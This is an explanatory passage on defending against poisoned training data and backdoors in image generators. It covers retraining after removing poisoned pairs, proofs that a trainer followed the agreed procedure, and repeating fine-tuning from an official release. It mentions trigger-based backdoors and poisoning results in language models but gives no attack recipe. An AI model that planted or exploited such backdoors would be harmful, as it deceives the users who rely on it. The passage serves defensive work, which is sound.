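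Retraining might work even if the developer misses some of the poisoned pairs. If image generators need a minimum number of poisoned examples, as the language models tested by Souly and colleagues seemed to, removing most of the pairs could be enough. Removing everything from a suspect source would be safer, but some good pictures would be lost.

Companies that pay someone else to train a model need protection against a dishonest trainer as well as poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could supply a mathematical proof of having followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the client provides or can verify. This would block their attack on the random numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. It also wouldn't stop poisoned pairs, because a trainer can follow the procedure on bad data.

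Someone who downloads a finished generator usually has neither the training data nor the checkpoints. If the generator is an altered version of a public model, the user can go back to the official release and repeat the fine-tuning with data they trust. This avoids the search for a trigger but loses whatever the altered version had learned to draw.
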